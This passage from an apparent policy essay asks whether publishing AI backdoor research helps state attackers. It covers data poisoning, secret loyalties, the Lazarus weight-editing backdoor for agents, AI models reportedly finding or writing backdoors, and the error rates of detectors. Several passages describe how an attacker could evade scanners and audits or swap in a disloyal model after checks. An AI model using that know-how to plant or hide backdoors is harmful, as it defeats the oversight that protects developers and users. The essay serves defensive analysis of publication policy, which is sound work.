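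AI systems can also now work out some of these attacks themselves, so withholding a paper protects less than it once did.

### What a reader can get from a paper

A paper on backdoors can help an attacker in several ways, and they are worth different amounts to different readers.

| Kind of help | Example | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|
| The idea | A model can behave normally until it meets a trigger | Almost nobody, because the idea is old |
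| Proof that it works | 250 documents can be enough to plant a simple backdoor | An agency deciding whether to pay for a project |
| Code | A program that carries out the attack on a test model | A group with few skilled programmers |
| What detectors miss | Black-box audits failed to find a secret loyalty | Any attacker, including a very skilled one |
| Saved time | A record of approaches that failed | An agency in a hurry or with many targets |

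The idea of hiding malicious behaviour in a neural network has been public for more than a decade. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) credits a researcher named Geigel with doing it first, in 2013.

Proof that an attack works is often more useful to an agency than the details, so a paper can help even when it leaves them out. An agency that had thought poisoning a large model was hopeless would have a reason to fund the work after Souly and colleagues' result.

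Published code saves a small team a lot of effort, but research code is usually written for the particular models the researchers studied. Unlike the finished tools that the Shadow Brokers leaked, it also lacks a means of delivery, so the attacker must find a way to get the altered model to a victim.

Information about detectors may help a strong agency most, because its own experiments can't easily show what defenders check. Lamerton and Roger concluded that monitoring training data is a primary defence against secret loyalties, so an attacker who reads their work can learn to take the most care with that data. The Hacker News reported that Microsoft has published three signs its scanner uses to detect a poisoned model. An attacker can now check a model for the same signs before releasing it.

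### What the agency has to supply itself

No paper gives an agency access to a particular company's training data or weights, just as reading about Q got nobody into Juniper's network.

An attacker with good enough access might hardly need backdoor research at all. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note labelled as rough, discusses an attacker who trains a disloyal copy of a model separately and swaps it for the real one after the company has finished its checks. The author thinks this could be much easier than a sophisticated poisoning attack, and suspects that the leading AI companies don't yet reliably prevent it. The reasoning seems right, since an intruder who can replace the whole model doesn't have to sneak examples past a data filter.

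The agency also needs to hide its involvement. Banerjee and Aarne think the risk of being identified restrains states, because an attack on American companies could damage diplomatic relations and bring retaliation. A published method may help slightly, because investigators who found it in a model would learn little about who had used it if thousands of people could have. Flame's makers, by contrast, used their own version of a collision attack, which analysts could study for clues to who they were.

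An agency also has to choose a target. If it wants to read a foreign ministry's documents, it has to learn which model the ministry uses, whether the ministry will soon replace it, and what the model can access.

Finally, the agency must be able to exploit the result. Suppose a backdoored model writes a flaw into a program for a defence contractor. The agency gains nothing unless the flaw survives review, the contractor runs the program, and the agency can find the program and connect to it. This step was easier for Crypto AG's owners, because they were already intercepting the messages that the weak machines encrypted.

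### An example with invented numbers

One way to combine these is to treat an operation as a series of steps that must all succeed:

chance of success = access × technique × concealment × usefulness

Each number is the probability that a step works if the earlier ones did. Technique means making the model do what the agency wants, and concealment means nobody finds the backdoor before the agency has used it. All the figures here are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

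| Agency | Access | Technique | Concealment | Usefulness | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, before the paper | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5% |
| Strong, after | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.75% |
| Weak, before | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3% |
| Weak, after | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| Strong but new to AI, before | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5% |
| Strong but new to AI, after | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5% |

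The paper doubles the weak agency's chance of success, but this is an increase of only 0.3 percentage points, about the same as the strong agency's 0.25. The agency that is strong but new to AI gains 2 points, nearly seven times as much as the weak one. On these numbers, publication does the most harm when it helps an agency that can get into AI companies but doesn't yet know what to do there.

Even perfect technique would raise the first strong agency's chance only from 4.5 to 5 percent. If a paper on detectors' blind spots instead raised the agency's concealment from 0.5 to 0.8, its chance would rise to 7.2 percent.

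But defenders also read published research. Suppose the paper that raises the strong agency's technique to 0.95 also leads companies to check their models better, so concealment falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The agency's chance is then 3.8 percent, lower than before publication.

The formula leaves out saved time because that affects how many operations an agency can attempt. If each attempt has a 4.5 percent chance of success, five independent attempts give about a 21 percent chance of at least one success, and ten give about 37 percent. Real attempts wouldn't be fully independent, since one discovery would prompt everyone else to start looking.

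### Do agencies already have the technique?

How much published research would help a strong agency depends mostly on how advanced its own techniques already are, so it matters whether agencies have the kind of lead in machine learning that they once had in cryptology.

There are good reasons to doubt that intelligence agencies are ahead of published research on AI backdoors. Universities and companies developed this field and published their work, whereas GCHQ kept its early work on public-key encryption secret. Companies also build the leading models and own most of the computers needed to train them.

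Government spending also suggests that the US Defense Department buys much of its AI from outside. Banerjee and Aarne report that the potential value of the department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. We can learn little from these figures about secret work inside intelligence agencies, though.

An agency doesn't need a leading model to learn how to plant backdoors. Lamerton and Roger used open-weight models, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, funded their project. A national intelligence agency could download the same models and afford many times as many computers.

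Agencies can also get expertise by hiring researchers or recruiting employees who stay in their jobs at AI companies. Some governments can compel a company to help. ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, warns in *Safeguarding Academia* (2025) that foreign intelligence services and their proxies may exploit students and research at American academic institutions. An agency that steals a laboratory's drafts gets its results before they are published.

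IARPA's TrojAI programme is the clearest public sign of backdoor research done for the agencies themselves. Its purpose was defensive, but people paid by the American intelligence community have been planting backdoors in test models since about 2019. TrojAI doesn't show that any agency has planted one in an operation, and its difficulties with large language models don't suggest that the agencies had a secret solution it could have used.

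Snowden leaked his documents in 2013, the year of Geigel's paper, so they can't show what agencies did once research on AI backdoors had grown.

I think the large agencies most likely know the published attacks well but are not many years ahead of public research. If so, most individual papers would help them little, because their experts could do similar work. But those experts would have learned much of what they know from published papers, so the literature as a whole could have helped an agency a great deal even if no single paper did. An agency without a lead would also learn something from a really new result, at the same time as everyone else.

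### Lazarus

In November 2026, Microsoft researchers published a backdoor method called Lazarus, which makes a very small change to a finished model's weights and needs no retraining (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026, *Lazare, veni foras*). They tested it on models that act as agents, where software carries out the commands the model writes. When the trigger appears, the model writes the attacker's command instead of continuing its task. The command can fetch a longer program from the internet, so the damage depends mainly on the agent's permissions.

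On a model with 8 billion parameters, the attack worked in at least 98.8 percent of test cases with the trigger, and the model never produced the command in tests without it. Results on other models varied more. A 27-billion-parameter model produced the command 51 percent of the time in one version of the experiment and 84 percent in another. A single edit meant to work with several agent programs succeeded between 26 and 75 percent of the time.

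Most of these rates come from recorded sessions, in which the researchers checked whether the model would have written the command at the right point. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they need more tests with agents acting freely.

The tampered models also performed fairly normally. The original 27-billion-parameter model completed 41 of 88 computer tasks, and two tampered versions each completed 37. Each model attempted each task only once, so a gap this small could be due to chance, and a buyer would be unlikely to notice it.

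Banerjee and Aarne considered direct changes to a model's weights less of a threat than data poisoning because they expected such changes to leave obvious traces. Lazarus does leave traces, but it makes their expectation look too optimistic.

An attacker still needs a way to change the model's weights. Microsoft says that a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could provide one, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. The company had not seen any attacker use the technique. That is mildly reassuring, but a company would be least likely to have seen an attack that is new and well hidden.

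### An attack that an AI system helped to find

Zeng and colleagues write that Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model, discovered the central idea "autonomously" in February 2026. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* reports that Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, asked Claude to investigate whether someone could backdoor a model without retraining it. Claude then reportedly found much of the technique and improved it over several experiments.

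A person chose the question, and the researchers then spent months developing the method and testing it on more models. The claim about Claude's share of the work comes from the researchers themselves, and outsiders would need the full record of the session to judge it. But Opus 4.5 was a commercial product, so if it could get this far for Microsoft, it or a similar model might do so for an agency whose staff asked the same question. In that case, keeping the paper secret would have delayed the agency by less time than the researchers spent on it.

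Despite this episode, publication may still make a difference. Researchers had already published ways to plant backdoors by editing weights, and Opus 4.5 had presumably learned from some of those papers, so its discovery may be partly a result of earlier publication. Asking the right question also took some expertise, and an agency with no machine-learning researchers might not have thought to ask it.

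Wang, Lu and Li tested the ability more systematically in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026). They gave five AI models the weights of a small neural network and a plain-language description of the desired backdoor. The AI models had to edit the weights without running the network or seeing examples from its task.

All five succeeded on a simple network that recognises handwritten digits. Only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also succeeded on the other two targets, an image classifier and a half-billion-parameter language model that sorted news articles into four categories. Adding a trigger word made the edited language model label all 1,710 test articles as sports. Its accuracy on articles without the trigger word changed by less than one percentage point.

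This is far from a secret loyalty in a commercial model, because the targets were tiny and choosing the wrong category is much simpler than acting on someone's behalf. Four of the five AI models also failed on at least one target, so an agency in late 2026 couldn't rely on whichever model it had to provide the technique. But a strong model can already provide some of the expertise that a weak agency lacks, as the paper did in the invented example.

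### Doubts about the defence

Microsoft's proposed defence also relies on AI. Zeng and colleagues had AI agents build a detector that didn't need a model's original weights for comparison. It caught 32 of 35 tampered models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones.

A false-alarm rate of nearly 10 percent would be a serious problem on a large public site. Suppose such a site held 10,000 models and someone had tampered with ten of them. The detector would catch about nine and also flag roughly 970 clean models, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. The detector might still be useful for choosing which models to examine more closely.

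The researchers also asked two leading AI models to inspect the weights directly:

| Auditor | Tampered models it flagged | Tampered models it called clean | Clean models it called clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56% | 41% | 93% |

Astra never approved a tampered model, but it gave no verdict on 99 percent of the clean ones, so a buyer could hardly use it to approve anything. Opus 5.5 approved clean models but also many tampered ones.

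Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, thought Microsoft's recommendation needed scrutiny. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, he objected that Microsoft's article gave no operational detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs. The paper does give detection and false-alarm rates, but only for laboratory tests. He also argued that catching experimental changes doesn't show that a scanner would catch "an attacker designing around the scanner".

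The second objection is hard to answer. All the tampered models in the test came from applying variations of one method to three original models, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that detection works on other kinds of edit. The paper also explains what the detector measures, so an agency could keep adjusting its edit until the detector no longer flagged it.

Papailiopoulos told Help Net Security that no scan can prove a model safe and that detecting a backdoor reliably requires comparing the model with its original weights. Neither that comparison nor a signature helps if the original was already compromised.

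### What should researchers publish?

AI researchers were discussing restraint in publishing years before Lazarus. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) recommended exploring alternatives to full openness: assessing the risks before publishing in areas of special concern, sharing some work only in ways that favour security, and letting people use a system without giving them a copy.

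Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing AI research helps defenders more than attackers. One factor in their framework is whether adequate defences are possible, which varies from one backdoor paper to another.

Souly and colleagues' result was a good candidate for publication because developers could respond by filtering data and testing models more carefully. An outside attacker still had to get the 250 documents into the training data, which was always harder than writing them.

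Lazarus is a closer case, because anyone can apply it to weights they control and the defences are incomplete. Microsoft's researchers first shared the finding privately with security teams at Microsoft and other organisations, then published it with the detector about nine months after the discovery. Zeng and colleagues recommend this kind of delay for severe vulnerabilities, following the practice for flaws in ordinary software.

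A company that learns of a software flaw can usually write a patch that removes it, but no patch stops someone from editing an open-weight model on his own computer. The delay therefore only gave people time to develop checks and warn those who distribute models.

Research on secret loyalties raises a harder question, because defenders need disloyal models to practise on. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper by Kwon and colleagues for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that researchers should prioritise this threat. It also argues that the threat is manageable, partly because a secret loyalty has to favour somebody in particular, which gives defenders something to look for. The proposals in Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* include building disloyal models for testing and measuring how well existing defences work on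 them.

They also recommend standards for sharing these models responsibly. One author, speaking personally, has suggested going further by publishing what researchers learn from the models but not how they made them. This would keep the method from weak attackers. It would also make the results harder to check, and other laboratories might have to rediscover the method before they could test a new defence. Giving vetted researchers the finished models would solve part of that problem.

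Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers. They rate insiders and terrorist groups as moderately likely, and they think criminals have little reason to bother because theft and extortion pay better. If they are right, keeping research secret is less useful than it would be against ordinary criminals, because states are also the attackers best able to do their own research or steal someone else's.

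One proposal is for the US government to organise exercises in which intelligence-agency teams test AI companies' security while private machine-learning firms try to poison leading models. This split fits the view that agencies are better at gaining access than at machine learning, though there may be other reasons for it.

Such exercises could test real systems without producing a public guide to attacking them. But the agencies would learn in detail how to get into AI companies, and American rules sometimes allow the government to keep a vulnerability secret. After Dual_EC_DRBG, a company might reasonably want a binding promise that the testers will report everything they find.

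A staged release is another compromise. Researchers could publish the finding and the defence first, give the attack code to vetted laboratories, and release it more widely once defenders have had time to act. As in Inman's argument about less advanced countries, the delay would matter most to groups that couldn't write the code themselves, because a strong agency could probably reproduce the attack from the paper.

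Research on evading detectors deserves more caution, since it could help a strong agency too. Forethought's note suggests that if attackers gain a large advantage from practising against a company's audits, the company should restrict information about how it conducts them. The note treats the size of that advantage as an open question that researchers could test by giving one team the defenders' audit code and seeing whether the team can train a disloyal model that passes the audit.

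Keeping audits private also has drawbacks, because outsiders can't tell whether a secret test is any good, and an intruder or a recruited employee could steal it. A company could publish its general method and error rates but keep the exact test questions secret and change them often, so that an agency that stole one set would have to steal the next one too.
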